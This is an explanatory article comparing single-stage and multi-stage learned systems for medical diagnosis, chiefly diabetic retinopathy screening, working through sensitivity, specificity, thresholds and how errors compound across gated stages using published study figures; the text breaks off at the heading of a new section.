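# Single-stage and multi-stage learned systems in medical diagnosis

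## What the stages of a diagnostic system are

A diagnostic AI system takes medical data about a patient, such as a photograph, a scan or a written history, and returns a diagnosis or a recommendation to refer the patient to a specialist. A single-stage, or end-to-end, system uses one learned model to go directly from the data to the answer, so there is no intermediate decision to inspect. A multi-stage system, or pipeline, has two or more stages in sequence, at least one of them learned, and each stage after the first uses the output of the one before. A stage is a step with its own input and output that can be tested separately from the rest of the system. The output that one stage passes to the next, such as a list of findings, is called an intermediate output.

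The choice of design affects how accurate a system is, how people discover its mistakes and whether a clinician can intervene before a mistake affects the patient. It matters most when the user has no specialist training in the disease. Eye screening for people with diabetes is a good first example because its human graders already work in steps.

### One patient through eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina. The first visible sign is usually a microaneurysm, a red dot where a capillary wall bulges. Other signs include bleeds and yellow fatty deposits (hard exudates). In proliferative disease, new vessels grow and can also bleed.

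Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes has a routine check at a general practice, and a nurse photographs both eyes. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of screening in 10 Danish practices. The staff member darkens the room, positions the patient, waits at least 20 seconds between photographs so that the flash doesn't spoil them, checks the pictures by eye and sends them to a program called RetinaLyze. About 15 seconds later, the program returns each photograph with black circles around the red lesions and a colour: green for no changes, yellow for a few, red for more than three, and grey for a picture too poor to analyse. The staff member then tells the patient the result.

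RetinaLyze does not grade retinopathy. A human grader would go on to place the eye on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which has five levels from no retinopathy to proliferative disease, and a written rule would determine the action for that grade. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025) notes that many programmes reduce the scale to two outcomes, referable or not.

That last rule matters more than it seems to. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) turned four published grading texts into executable rules and searched for eyes that the rules fail to cover. Under the English screening definitions of December 2025, an eye whose only finding is a hard exudate gets no retinopathy grade, because the lowest grade requires an eye free of any sign of retinopathy and the next admits exudates only alongside other signs. A human grader resolves such a case without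 noticing the gap, but a programmer has to decide how to handle it. Rovai and Rovai also applied the English text and a 2017 version of the international scale to annotated photographs. On one public dataset, the two texts led to different referral decisions for 26.8% of the eyes on which both gave a decision. This figure assumes that none of the retinas is swollen, which a colour photograph cannot show. Without that assumption, nobody can settle the disagreements from the photographs.

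A single-stage system performs every step between the photograph and the referral. It learns from photographs that people have labelled, without being given a definition of a microaneurysm or of moderate disease, so it picks up the referral rule from the labels. For example, the classifiers that Rovai and Rovai trained on different texts each reproduced the decisions of the text behind its labels. An outsider can find a gap in a written rule by reading it, but in a trained network the same gap shows up only as odd behaviour on certain eyes.

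No model covers taking the photograph, telling the patient, booking and attending the appointment, or the specialist's examination. A person or a separate model may check the photograph's quality, or developers may add "ungradable", meaning too poor for a diagnosis, to the answers the diagnostic network can give.

### Four designs

In the oldest design, a programmer writes every step. Early computer-aided detection for mammograms used image processing and pattern recognition written this way, and *Deep convolutional neural networks for mammography* (Abdelhafiz, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes false alarms as its biggest problem. Part of the approach survives in *A Stage-Wise Explainable Pipeline for Arteriolar-to-Venular Ratio Estimation and Retinopathy Screening* (Karuppannan, V and colleagues, 2026), which uses learned models to outline the arteries and veins of the retina and hand-written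 geometry for the rest. The program locates the optic disc, measures vessel widths in a ring around it, divides artery width by vein width for the two largest pairs, and flags the eye if the lower ratio is under 0.67. If it finds fewer than two arteries or two veins, it gives no result and logs the reason. On 30 photographs, half of them from diseased eyes, it raised one false alarm and missed no diseased eyes, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. Karuppannan and colleagues fixed the 0.67 cutoff in advance and do not claim that it is clinically calibrated.

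Developers can also train each stage as a separate model. *HierarchiRetina* (Uddin, Farhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retinopathy system whose stages follow the order that human graders use. One network decides whether a photograph shows any retinopathy, and if it finds none, processing stops. Otherwise, other networks outline the vessels and four types of lesion, and a final network assigns the grade or marks the photograph as ungradable. A well-known earlier example is the retinal scan system of De Fauw and colleagues (2018), which first finds tissue changes and then makes a diagnosis.

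A later stage does not necessarily use what an earlier one produces. When Uddin and colleagues removed the lesion maps, or swapped them between photographs, their measure of grading agreement changed by at most 0.0003. The grading network also receives the photograph itself, and it had learned to grade without the maps. Anyone who saw the lesions and the grade side by side on the system's screen would naturally but wrongly take the lesions as the reason for the grade. Some intermediate outputs also mean nothing to a clinician. Abdelhafiz and colleagues describe mammography systems in which a network trained on small patches of the image passes numerical features to a second model for the whole image.

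A third possibility is to train the whole system at once while forcing it to commit to readable findings on the way. The reference point is Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck is a network that must predict named clinical findings and then derives the diagnosis from those findings alone. If $x$ is the image, $g(x)$ the predicted findings and $f(g(x))$ the diagnosis, joint training minimises

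$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

where $y$ is the true diagnosis, $c_j$ is the true value of finding $j$, and each $L$ measures an error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the findings count. As it shrinks towards zero the system becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, free to fill the middle layer with whatever helps. As it grows without limit, the result is the same as training the findings model first and then training the diagnosis on its predictions. Koh and colleagues also tried training the two halves entirely apart, with the diagnostic half learning from correct findings that it would never reliably receive in use.

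The paper compared all of these designs on 36,369 knee X-ray examples. The target was the severity of arthritis, and the middle layer held ten findings such as bone spurs. The root mean square error (lower is better) was 0.418 for both joint training and findings-first training, 0.435 for halves trained apart, and 0.441 for the end-to-end network. On photographs of birds, the end-to-end network did best, with 17.5% wrong, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two. A readable middle layer therefore did not reduce accuracy on the medical task but did on the birds, and one result of each kind is not enough to show which is typical.

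Newer systems follow this scheme less strictly. *CBVLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, without further training. The model is given a prompt that lists the named findings and returns the retinopathy grade that goes with them. *PARAGraph* (2026) grades from a graph of lesions, their sizes and their positions, but adds a branch that works from the whole image for cases where the lesion evidence is unreliable. This branch makes the system more robust, but it also means that the lesions no longer fully explain the grade.

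The remaining design uses a single network to go from image to referral. Histories of this design in eye screening usually start with Gulshan and colleagues, whose 2016 network came close to expert performance on large private datasets. Karuppannan and colleagues argue against the design with an imagined output, "retinopathy, p=0.87", which gives a clinician nothing to check. They add that a network may rely on a shortcut, a feature such as the make of camera that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. Both objections concern what people can see and test. Whether the design is also less accurate has to be settled by experiment, and the knee and bird results already differ.

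Some papers use "two-stage" or "sequential" to describe steps outside the model. In Singapore's national programme, according to *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs*, AI replaced the first human grader, and a more skilled grader reviews every case it flags. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement, with AI as the first reader and arbitration. The AI in such a programme may itself have one stage or several. In other cases, the extra step is another medical test. *A health economic pilot study comparing two diabetic retinopathy screening strategies* describes an Oslo pathway in which patients get a cross-sectional scan of the retina only if photographs suggest swelling at its centre. Of 90 patients, 18 would have needed the scan, and 6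 of those 18 had the swelling. Specialists read both tests, so this "sequential" strategy uses no AI.

### Sensitivity, specificity and thresholds

All four designs face the same basic test, which is to compare their answers with the truth and count. In the Danish study every patient later had photographs taken through dilated pupils at an eye clinic, and two ophthalmologists graded those. For 336 photographs from general practice, the counts came out like this:

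| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: retinopathy | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| Software: no retinopathy | 5 | 286 | 291 |
| Total | 19 | 317 | 336 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, here 14 of 19, or 73.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 286 of 317, or 90.2%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 diseased cases, and Krogh and colleagues give a 95% interval from 51.2% to 88.2%. They also excluded photographs on which the two ophthalmologists disagreed about whether there was any retinopathy, which may have inflated the software's measured accuracy.

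Neither measure depends directly on how common the disease is, but the chance that a patient's result is correct does. Only 14 of the 45 flagged photographs came from diseased eyes, so about two-thirds of positive results were wrong. A clear result was right 98.3% of the time, only 4 percentage points above the 94.3% that a program would have achieved by clearing everybody.

Most systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and someone must choose the decision threshold above which a score counts as positive. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no output, with ties counting half, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The 0.82 that Krogh and colleagues report matches that average,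 so it adds no information beyond those two figures.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without any retraining. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold of their first network at 0.2392, using a formula that weights sensitivity twice as heavily as specificity. On their 58,689 test photographs, the complete system reached a sensitivity of 0.832 for referral and a specificity of 0.947. At a threshold of 0.675, sensitivity would fall to 0.795 and specificity would rise to 0.969, and the first network would stop 3,779 photographs with retinopathy instead of 2,459. When two designs are compared at only one threshold each, the difference in their results may therefore be due more to the thresholds than to the designs.

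### Non-expert users, and reliability in their hands

A non-expert user is someone without specialist training in the diagnosis who takes the image, enters the history or acts on the result. In eye screening, these are three people with different jobs.

The operator takes the photograph. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, the protocol for a US clinic trial, provides operators with two days of training and live feedback on image quality, and counts three failed attempts as ungradable. The Danish operators had instructional videos, supervised practice and a camera that showed each picture for two seconds. RetinaLyze flagged none of their photographs as poor, but two human checkers judged 18.6% of them ungradable.

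The generalist clinician, typically a family doctor, decides what to do with the result. US regulators approved IDx-DR in 2018 to read photographs without a physician reviewing them on the spot, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the system only selects patients for referral and leaves the final diagnosis to a specialist. Without AI, generalists can refer patients liberally. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, primary care physicians who read the photographs themselves referred 34.5% of patients, although only 13.6% had suspected retinopathy.

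The patient also has to act on the result. Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, tracked 3,121 examinations at Pennsylvania clinics that ended with advice to see an eye specialist or optometrist. Ophthalmologists rather than software graded the photographs. Only 32.3% of the examinations led to a visit within six months, though the records may miss visits outside the hospital network. Giving patients their results on the spot may help. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, list four studies of specialist follow-up after AI screening, with rates from 35.5% to 64%. The highest rate comes from the ACCESS trial in young people, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up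 for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, where 16 of 25 participants with a positive result completed an eye visit. In the control group 18 of 82 did, but they had no positive result to prompt a visit, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of AI itself.

Put together, these jobs give a measure of reliability in non-expert hands: the share of people with the disease who end up correctly referred. Among people with the disease,

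$$\text{reliability}=P(\text{usable input})\times P(\text{correct reading}\mid\text{usable input})\times P(\text{correct action}\mid\text{correct reading})$$

Correct action means that the clinic sends the referral and the patient takes it up. The measure excludes healthy people, so it needs to be reported with specificity. Otherwise, a clinic could score perfectly by referring everybody. The measure also excludes patients referred because their photographs were unusable. Referring them is a sensible precaution, but each one takes up a specialist visit without a diagnosis from the system.

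No single study above measures all three factors, but a rough calculation can combine them. Of the 19 Danish photographs with disease, 15 were usable and the software flagged 12 of those, or 63% of the original 19. At the Pennsylvania follow-up rate, 20% of people with disease would reach a specialist, compared with 40% at the ACCESS rate. This calculation mixes three populations and relies on only 19 photographs, so it doesn't describe any actual clinic. It does suggest that better follow-up would help more than better software, since reading every usable photograph correctly would raise the 20% only to about 25%.

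## How errors pass through a chain of decisions

When a system reads an image in several stages, the chance of a correct reading is the product of one probability for each stage. The arithmetic is simplest for hard gates, which are stages whose yes-or-no decision determines whether later stages receive the case. The first network of HierarchiRetina is one example.

### The sensitivity of a chain

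Take a patient who has the disease ($D$), and let $A_i$ be the event that stage $i$ flags the case. The system finds the disease only if every stage flags it, so by the definition of conditional probability

$$\text{sensitivity}=P(A_1\mid D)\times P(A_2\mid D,A_1)\times\cdots\times P(A_n\mid D,A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

No factor is larger than 1, so a chain of hard gates is never more sensitive than its least sensitive gate. Adding a gate can lower the sensitivity but never raise it. For healthy people, the same product gives the share who pass every gate and become false alarms, so adding a gate can reduce false alarms but never increase them.

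It is tempting to test each stage separately on all cases and multiply the results, but that ignores the conditions in the formula. For two stages with separately measured sensitivities $s_1$ and $s_2$, the correct figure is

$$s_1s_2+\operatorname{Cov}(A_1,A_2\mid D)$$

The covariance between two stages' errors is zero if the stages fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same patients. Two stages with 90% sensitivity each have a combined sensitivity of 81% if their failures are independent, 90% if they miss exactly the same patients, and 80% if they never miss the same one. For five stages at 95%, the figures are 77%, 95% and 75%. Since a faint lesion in a blurred photograph is hard for any network, multiplying the stages' sensitivities will often overestimate how much disease a chain misses. For the same reason, multiplying their false-positive rates can overestimate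 how many false alarms a second stage removes.

Doshi and Shah (2026), in *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, published enough figures to check this. In their design, a small network on the clinic's computer decides whether a photograph shows referable retinopathy, and only flagged photographs go to a large network on a remote server for grading. The test set had 733 photographs, of which 298 were referable. The published rates correspond to these counts:

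| Who decides on referral | Referable photographs missed (of 298) | False alarms (of 435) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network alone | 3 | 68 |
| Large network alone | 12 | 35 |
| Both must agree to refer | 15 | 34 |

Multiplying the two false-alarm rates, 15.6% and 8.0%, gives an expected five or six false alarms when both networks must agree. The chain produced 34, because the small network also wrongly flagged all but one of the photographs that the large network wrongly flagged. The two networks had no misses in common, but the small network made only three, too few to draw a firm conclusion. Compared with the large network alone, the chain removed one false alarm and added three misses. Its main benefit was that the clinic uploaded only half as many photographs.

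Doshi and Shah prefer a rule they call a safety floor, which lets the large network grade a flagged photograph but not cancel the referral. Sensitivity stays at the small network's 99.0%, but its 68 false alarms also remain. Although the system still has two stages, referral depends only on the small network.

Multiplying accuracies is even less reliable, because accuracy mixes diseased and healthy cases and some cases stop early. *AI-powered hierarchical classification of ampullary neoplasms* describes a three-step system for growths where the bile duct enters the intestine. It separates normal from abnormal tissue, then benign growths from cancer, then low-grade from high-grade benign growths. On ordinary white-light images, the steps were 95.6%, 94.0% and 93.0% accurate. These multiply to 83.6%, but the final diagnosis was correct 91.8% of the time. The diagnosis of a normal image depends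 only on the first step, and the diagnosis of a cancer depends only on the first two.

The alternative to a hard gate is a soft hand-off, which passes a probability or several hypotheses to the next stage instead of a final decision. If disease $c$ belongs to a group $g$ of related diseases, and $x$ is the image, then

$$P(c\mid x)=P(\text{any disease}\mid x)\times P(g\mid\text{any disease},x)\times P(c\mid g,x)$$

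Suppose the three stages give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. The product is 0.34, which could still exceed a low final threshold. A hard gate at 0.5 after the first stage would have rejected the case, and the strong evidence from the later stages would not have been used.

A soft hand-off also has drawbacks. Every stage has to run on every case, and the later stages need to produce sensible results for healthy patients, who may be missing from their training data. HierarchiRetina's grading network, for example, cannot output "no retinopathy", so every healthy eye that passed the gate received a wrong final result. Uddin and colleagues assigned each of the system's 10,907 errors to a stage. These healthy eyes accounted for 43.5% of the errors, diseased eyes stopped at the gate for 22.5%, and grading mistakes for the remaining 34.0%.

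### A cascade and a flat model on the same eyes

To see whether separate stages help or hurt, a study has to keep everything else the same. *Beyond Multi-Stage Pipelines* (Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The preprint has the same lead author as HierarchiRetina but covers many eye diseases, several of which can occur in one photograph. It combines three public collections into 12,652 photographs with 39 possible labels, 38 for named conditions and one that pools 21 very rare ones. The test set has 2,454 photographs, 1,005 of them healthy.

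All three designs use the same type of image network, starting from the same general-purpose training, with the same image preparation. They differ in how they get from the image to the labels:

- The cascade has eight networks. One separates healthy from diseased eyes, a router assigns diseased eyes to one or more of six disease groups or the rare pool, and each of the six groups has its own classifier for the exact diagnosis. The screening network and the router are both hard gates.
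- The flat model is a single network that gives 39 separate probabilities for every photograph.
- The label-correlation model is also a single network, but it has a learned component for each label, and these components exchange information. Evidence of diabetic retinopathy can then raise the probability of the exudates that often accompany it.

In the results below, exact match is the share of photographs with all 39 labels right. The detection rate is the share of disease instances found, where an instance is one disease in one eye. F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score between 0 and 1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

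| Design | Exact match | Macro-F1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage cascade | 68.7% | 0.392 | 59.4% |
| Flat model | 67.9% | 0.443 | 62.1% |
| Flat model, four views averaged, new thresholds | 67.6% | 0.444 | 64.9% |
| Label-correlation model | 66.8% | 0.452 | 68.2% |
| Flat and label-correlation models blended, four views | 69.4% | 0.456 | 63.8% |

Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues then traced each of the 1,719 disease instances through the cascade. The screening gate lost 319 and the router lost 269, together 34.2% of the total. The fine classifiers lost 116, or 6.7%, and the cascade found the remaining 1,015. In terms of the chain formula, this is

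$$0.814\times0.808\times0.897=0.590$$

(The 59.4% in the table comes from using a cutoff of 0.5 for every disease, instead of the cascade's own thresholds.)

The fine classifiers look better than they were when losses are measured as a share of all instances: 6.7%, against 34.2% for the two gates combined. The fine classifiers received only the 1,131 instances that had passed both gates, and lost 10.3% of those. The screening gate lost 18.6% of the instances it received and the router lost 19.2%, so each gate's loss rate was about twice that of the fine classifiers.

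The cascade lost 588 of 1,719 instances of disease at its gates, about a third, but finished less than 3 points behind the model without gates because that flat model also missed about 652 instances. A loss at a gate puts the cascade behind only if the flat model would have found that instance, and many of these cases were hard for both. If the flat model had found all 588, all of its roughly 652 misses would have been among the other 1,131, most of which the cascade found. That is very unlikely for two systems built on the same type of network. The preprint doesn't count these shared misses, but it shows examples in individual photographs. The screening gate gave one eye with diabetic retinopathy a score of 0.24 and stopped it, and the flat model missed the disease too. In another eye, the router failed to send a macular hole to the right classifier, and the flat model also missed it.

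The tracing therefore shows where a case first dropped out, but not how many cases a better gate would save. Estimating that number requires replacing the gate's output with the correct answer and rerunning the rest of the system, a test called oracle substitution.

The cascade's small lead over the flat model on exact match, about 20 photographs, comes from healthy eyes. A healthy photograph counts as correct only if all 39 labels are negative. The cascade's screening gate can set them all to negative in one step, while the flat model must get each one right separately. The cascade's macro-F1 is clearly lower than the flat model's.

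### What zeros do to the AUC

The cascade's AUC, averaged over the labels, was 0.747, against 0.943 for the flat model. This gap is much larger than for any measure in the table, and most of it comes from how hard gates produce scores. When a gate stops a photograph, every disease behind the gate gets a score of zero. A diseased eye with a zero then ranks below every healthy eye with any positive score.

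Suppose that a fraction $m$ of diseased cases and a fraction $z$ of healthy cases get a zero, and that the AUC among the rest is $A$. Counting ties as half,

$$\text{AUC}=(1-m)\big(z+(1-z)A\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}mz$$

With $m=0.34$, $z=0.90$ and $A=0.95$, the result is 0.81. This low value reflects a real limitation, because no final threshold can bring back a case that a gate has stopped. Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that AUC is invalid for a gated system. But AUC describes performance across all thresholds, whereas the cascade runs with one fixed set of gates, so detection rate and F1 are fairer for comparing it with a flat model.

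The zeros also cause trouble when developers average the cascade with another model. If the flat model gives a disease 0.7 and the cascade gives it 0, the average is 0.35 and the disease falls below a cutoff of 0.5. In the experiment, blending the two models lowered the detection rate from 64.9% to 59.3%.

### How far to trust the fundus comparison

The label-correlation model's detection rate of 68.2% is the largest gain from any change of design. Part of that gain comes from flagging disease more often, since exact match fell by about a point. The third row of the table shows that detection can also rise without a change of design. Averaging the same flat network's output over mirrored copies of each photograph and choosing new thresholds raised the detection rate by 2.8 points, about as much as the gap between the flat model and the cascade.

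Uddin, Ferdous and colleagues also found a shortcut in their own cascade. One of the fine classifiers had to recognize cataract and general haziness of the image. Nearly all the cataracts came from one photograph collection and nearly all the haze from the other two. A version trained only on these cases reached an AUC of 1.000 in validation by recognizing the camera. The researchers then added photographs without either condition from each collection, in proportion to its share of positive cases, and the AUC fell to 0.983. Within single collections, the AUC was 0.987 for cataract and 0.954 for haze, so most of the classifier's performance did not depend on recognizing the camera. The staged design had probably made the shortcut easier to learn, because it narrowed the task to two conditions that came almost entirely from different cameras.

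Several limits apply to the whole study. Sixteen of the 39 labels have fewer than ten positive test cases, which makes macro-F1 unstable. The researchers trained the flat and label-correlation models only once each, so a difference of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. They spent more effort tuning the cascade, which should have helped it. No ophthalmologist reviewed the disease groups, and a more natural grouping might have made routing easier. The results give no sign that a cascade is more accurate, but they don't show that it is much worse.

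### Lowering the gate's threshold

If a gate stops too much disease, the obvious remedy is to lower its threshold. The preprint gives the screening gate's results at six thresholds, measured on 1,678 validation photographs. Applied to 1,000 people of whom 100 have an eye disease, and treating each photograph as one person, the rates give:

| Gate threshold | Diseased people stopped (of 100) | Healthy people passed on (of 900) |
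|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 23.0 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 17.5 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 13.8 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 132 |
| 0.1 | 10.4 | 181 |

Lowering the gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches about 3 more cases and adds about 53 false alarms, or 17 for each extra case caught. Later stages may still clear some of these false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds fewer than 5 false alarms per extra case. In the validation set, where 63% of the photographs were diseased, accuracy barely reflects the added false alarms, falling from 87.0% at 0.5 to 86.7% at 0.2. If one person in ten had the disease, it would fall from 90.5% to 85.5%.

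The last row also shows a limit on what a soft hand-off could achieve. Even at a threshold of 0.1, the gate stops a tenth of the people with disease, so two-thirds of the cases it misses at 0.5 have scores below 0.1. These are confident errors, and multiplying such a score by a later stage's probability still gives a number below 0.1. A soft hand-off would mainly help with the other third. The preprint recommends trying soft routing but does not test it.

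Improving the gate can help more than lowering its threshold. HierarchiRetina's developers increased the resolution of the gate's input from 512 to 768 pixels on each side and stopped altering training images in ways that erased small dots. A microaneurysm is only 2 or 3 pixels wide at the lower resolution. The share of mild retinopathy that passed the gate rose from 52.8% to 64.5%, with the same total number of photographs passing. Combining seven older networks reached only 53.4%.

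The best threshold also depends on the score used to choose it. Uddin and colleagues measured HierarchiRetina's agreement with human graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large grading errors more than small ones. Kappa would have been highest with the gate at the stricter threshold of 0.675. That threshold would have stopped more eyes with retinopathy, but it would also have stopped healthy eyes that the grading network would have misgraded, and the second effect would have raised kappa more than the first lowered it. A screening programme would usually give more weight to the missed retinopathy than to the misgraded healthy eyes.

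### EndoStrat and other staged systems that did better

Some studies report that multi-stage systems outperform single-stage ones, and the largest of those considered here concerns stomach cancer screening. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Endostrat*, used records of 8,829 patients from three hospitals in Hebei, China, with 20 to 30 endoscopy images per patient. Level 1 of their system, EndoStrat, separates low-risk patients from those who need priority review, meaning anyone with more than superficial inflammation. Level 2 scores how advanced the disease looks in the priority patients. The comparison model used the same type of image network and combined each patient's images in the same way, but assigned patients directly to one of four categories.

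| | First hospital (held-out patients) | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, EndoStrat Level 1 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.674 |
| AUC, four-class model | 0.659 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| Level 1 sensitivity | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Level 1 specificity | 26.1% | 25.1% | 21.1% |
| Patients with precancer or early cancer that Level 1 called low-risk | 15 of 257 | 12 of 196 | 50 of 621 |

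Level 1's lead is consistent across the hospitals, but the two models learned different tasks. Level 1 learned to answer the yes-or-no question on which the AUC is based, and its training weighted missed disease five times as heavily as a false alarm. The four-class model learned to separate four conditions, without that extra weight. More importantly, the two-level system's AUC comes from Level 1 alone, which is a single learned step. The comparison is therefore between two single-stage models, and the one trained on the yes-or-no question did better. Chen and colleagues write that their results cannot separate the effect of the two-level design from that of the other differences.

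They also tested Level 2 on every patient with more than superficial inflammation, including those whom Level 1 would have stopped. The performance of the whole chain is therefore unknown, although the formula gives a range. At the third hospital, Level 1 flagged at least 93.0% of patients with high-grade lesions or early cancer, and Level 2 placed 91.2% of the same group in its highest third. If the two levels never failed on the same patient, both would have succeeded for as few as 84%. If Level 2 also failed on every patient Level 1 missed, the figure would be 91%.

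EndoStrat's gate has milder consequences than the one in the fundus cascade. A low-risk result only changes the order in which doctors review cases, so an endoscopist still looks at every patient. The design gives up some speed so that the endoscopist has a chance to catch cases the gate missed. The gate's specificity is about 25%, so it moves only 11% to 20% of all patients out of the priority queue, depending on the hospital.

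Smaller studies report both losses and gains in accuracy from splitting a diagnosis into stages. In chest radiography, *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) reports 92.6% accuracy for a flat four-class model and 91.5% for a version that first separates normal from diseased images. The loss came mainly from the first decision, since a separate model for the type of disease was 95.0% accurate when it received only diseased images. For a shoulder tendon, *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* reports that two yes-or-no decisions in sequence did better than one three-way decision. Balanced accuracy, the average of the correct rates for each class, was 81.0% for the sequence and 77.1% for the single decision. On patients from outside the study's data, it was 68.1% and 64.5%. The confidence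 intervals overlapped in both cases.

Song, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Extractors, Aggregation Strategies, and Classification Hierarchies*, tested the two designs on 510 microscope slides of ovarian cancer. Their cascade first separates high-grade serous carcinoma, the most common type, from the rest, and then sorts the remaining slides into four other types. In all six configurations, the cascade detected 7 to 53 percentage points more of the high-grade serous cases than the flat model did. Part of this gap comes from the training method, which penalized mistakes on rare types much more heavily and so pushed the flat model away from the most common type. The cascade's first stage also had its own threshold, which the researchers chose on the same slides they used to measure the result. A flat model with a similarly adjusted threshold might have closed some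 of the gap.

Sometimes the flat and two-stage designs cannot be compared fairly. *Hierarchical detection of neonatal brain pathologies using a two-stage deep learning framework* examines brain scans of newborns, 12 of whom were premature and also had a structural brain problem. In that study, the flat model's labels count these babies as premature, while the second stage's labels use the structural problem. The two designs have different correct answers for the same baby, so their scores on these cases are not comparable.

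### Reading the same image again, or adding a new test

In nearly all these systems, every stage works from the same image or set of images. The final answer is therefore a function of the image $x$, and a single network could in principle learn that function. A second reading of the image may still help in practice, because the separate questions are easier to learn from limited data or because a slower, more detailed analysis is practical for only some patients, but it cannot recover information missing from the image. If a later stage adds a new measurement $z$, the answer depends on both $x$ and $z$, and no network that receives only $x$ can reproduce it.

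An earlier breast cancer study falls between these two situations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage classification strategy for breast cancer diagnosis using ultrasound-guided diffuse optical tomography*, combined ultrasound with a technique that shines near-infrared light into the breast to measure how much blood a lump contains. Turning the light measurements into a three-dimensional picture is slow, so the first stage uses only the ultrasound image and a simple chart of the raw light measurements to screen out lumps that are probably benign. The system builds the three-dimensional picture only for the remaining lumps, and a second stage combines all three inputs.

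The study included 254 patients, 85 of whom had cancer. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the first stage cleared 73.0% of benign lumps and wrongly cleared 3.0% of cancers. The full two-stage system had an AUC of 0.946, against 0.933 for a single-stage model that received all three inputs for every patient. The difference is small, and the published confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the 50 divisions reuse the same patients. The researchers also adjusted settings using the average results of those 50 runs and kept no untouched test set. When they used hand-designed features and radiologists' readings instead, the single-stage model had the higher AUC, 0.931 against 0.925.

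The second stage calculates its slow picture from the light measurements already used in the first stage, with the ultrasound as a guide, so it adds no new measurement of the patient. New information helps most clearly within the first stage. Ultrasound alone wrongly cleared 9.8% of cancers, and the light measurements alone wrongly cleared 9.4%. Averaging their predictions reduced this to 3.0% and cleared more benign lumps than either did alone. The two tests measure different properties of the lump, so they seem to have failed on different patients. The staging mainly saves time, since most benign lumps never need the slow calculation.

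A randomized trial in Hong Kong tested a second stage that adds a new measurement. The screening programme there refers patients to a specialist when a retinal photograph suggests diabetic macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina. Because a photograph is flat, it shows swelling only indirectly, and most of these referrals are unnecessary. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to take a cross-sectional scan that shows the swelling directly. In *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) added an OCT scan and an AI reading between the photograph and the referral. Their AI system checks the scan's quality, looks for oedema and can return a result of "uncertain".

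They first ran the system silently, without affecting care, on 603 patients with diabetes. It judged 86 of 1,200 scans ungradable and 49 of the rest uncertain. Its sensitivity for oedema was 98.8% and its specificity 90.7%. The trial then enrolled 276 patients whose photographs had already suggested oedema. In the control group, the programme referred everyone, as usual. In the other group, the referral decision also used the AI report. CUHK (2026), the university that ran the trial, gives the counts:

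| | Photograph only | Photograph, then OCT with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 137 |
| Referred | 139 | 54 |
| Referred and had oedema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without oedema | 96 | 13 |
| False-positive referrals, as a share of all referrals | 69.1% | 24.1% |

The false-positive rate in this trial is a share of referrals, so it isn't one minus specificity. Of the 96 patients without oedema in the AI group, the new pathway referred 13, which gives a specificity of 86.5%. In the control group, specificity was zero by design. The AI in the new pathway classified 39 patients as having oedema and 17 as uncertain, and ophthalmologists then decided who needed a referral. The "uncertain" category let the system pass the hardest scans to a person without forcing a yes or no.

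For ethical reasons, every patient in both groups eventually saw a specialist, so the researchers could check the 83 people whom the new pathway would not have referred. None had oedema. This is reassuring, but the pathway's true sensitivity could still be as low as about 91%, because the result rests on finding 41 out of 41 cases. The trial also provides no evidence about people whose photographs looked normal. The photograph is the first stage in the chain formula, and patients whose oedema it misses are never scanned, so the scan cannot correct those errors.

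The fall from 96 unnecessary referrals to 13 is far larger than any difference described above between staged and flat readings of the same image. It is unclear how much of the fall is due to the AI, because no third group had the scan read by a human. HealthDay (2026) notes that several of the researchers have industry ties and two hold related patents. Still, the trial's main result doesn't depend on a subtle difference between two networks. Most of the patients had no swelling, and a scan that can show swelling let the programme find that out before sending them to a specialist.

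## Finding tissue changes first, then diagnosing

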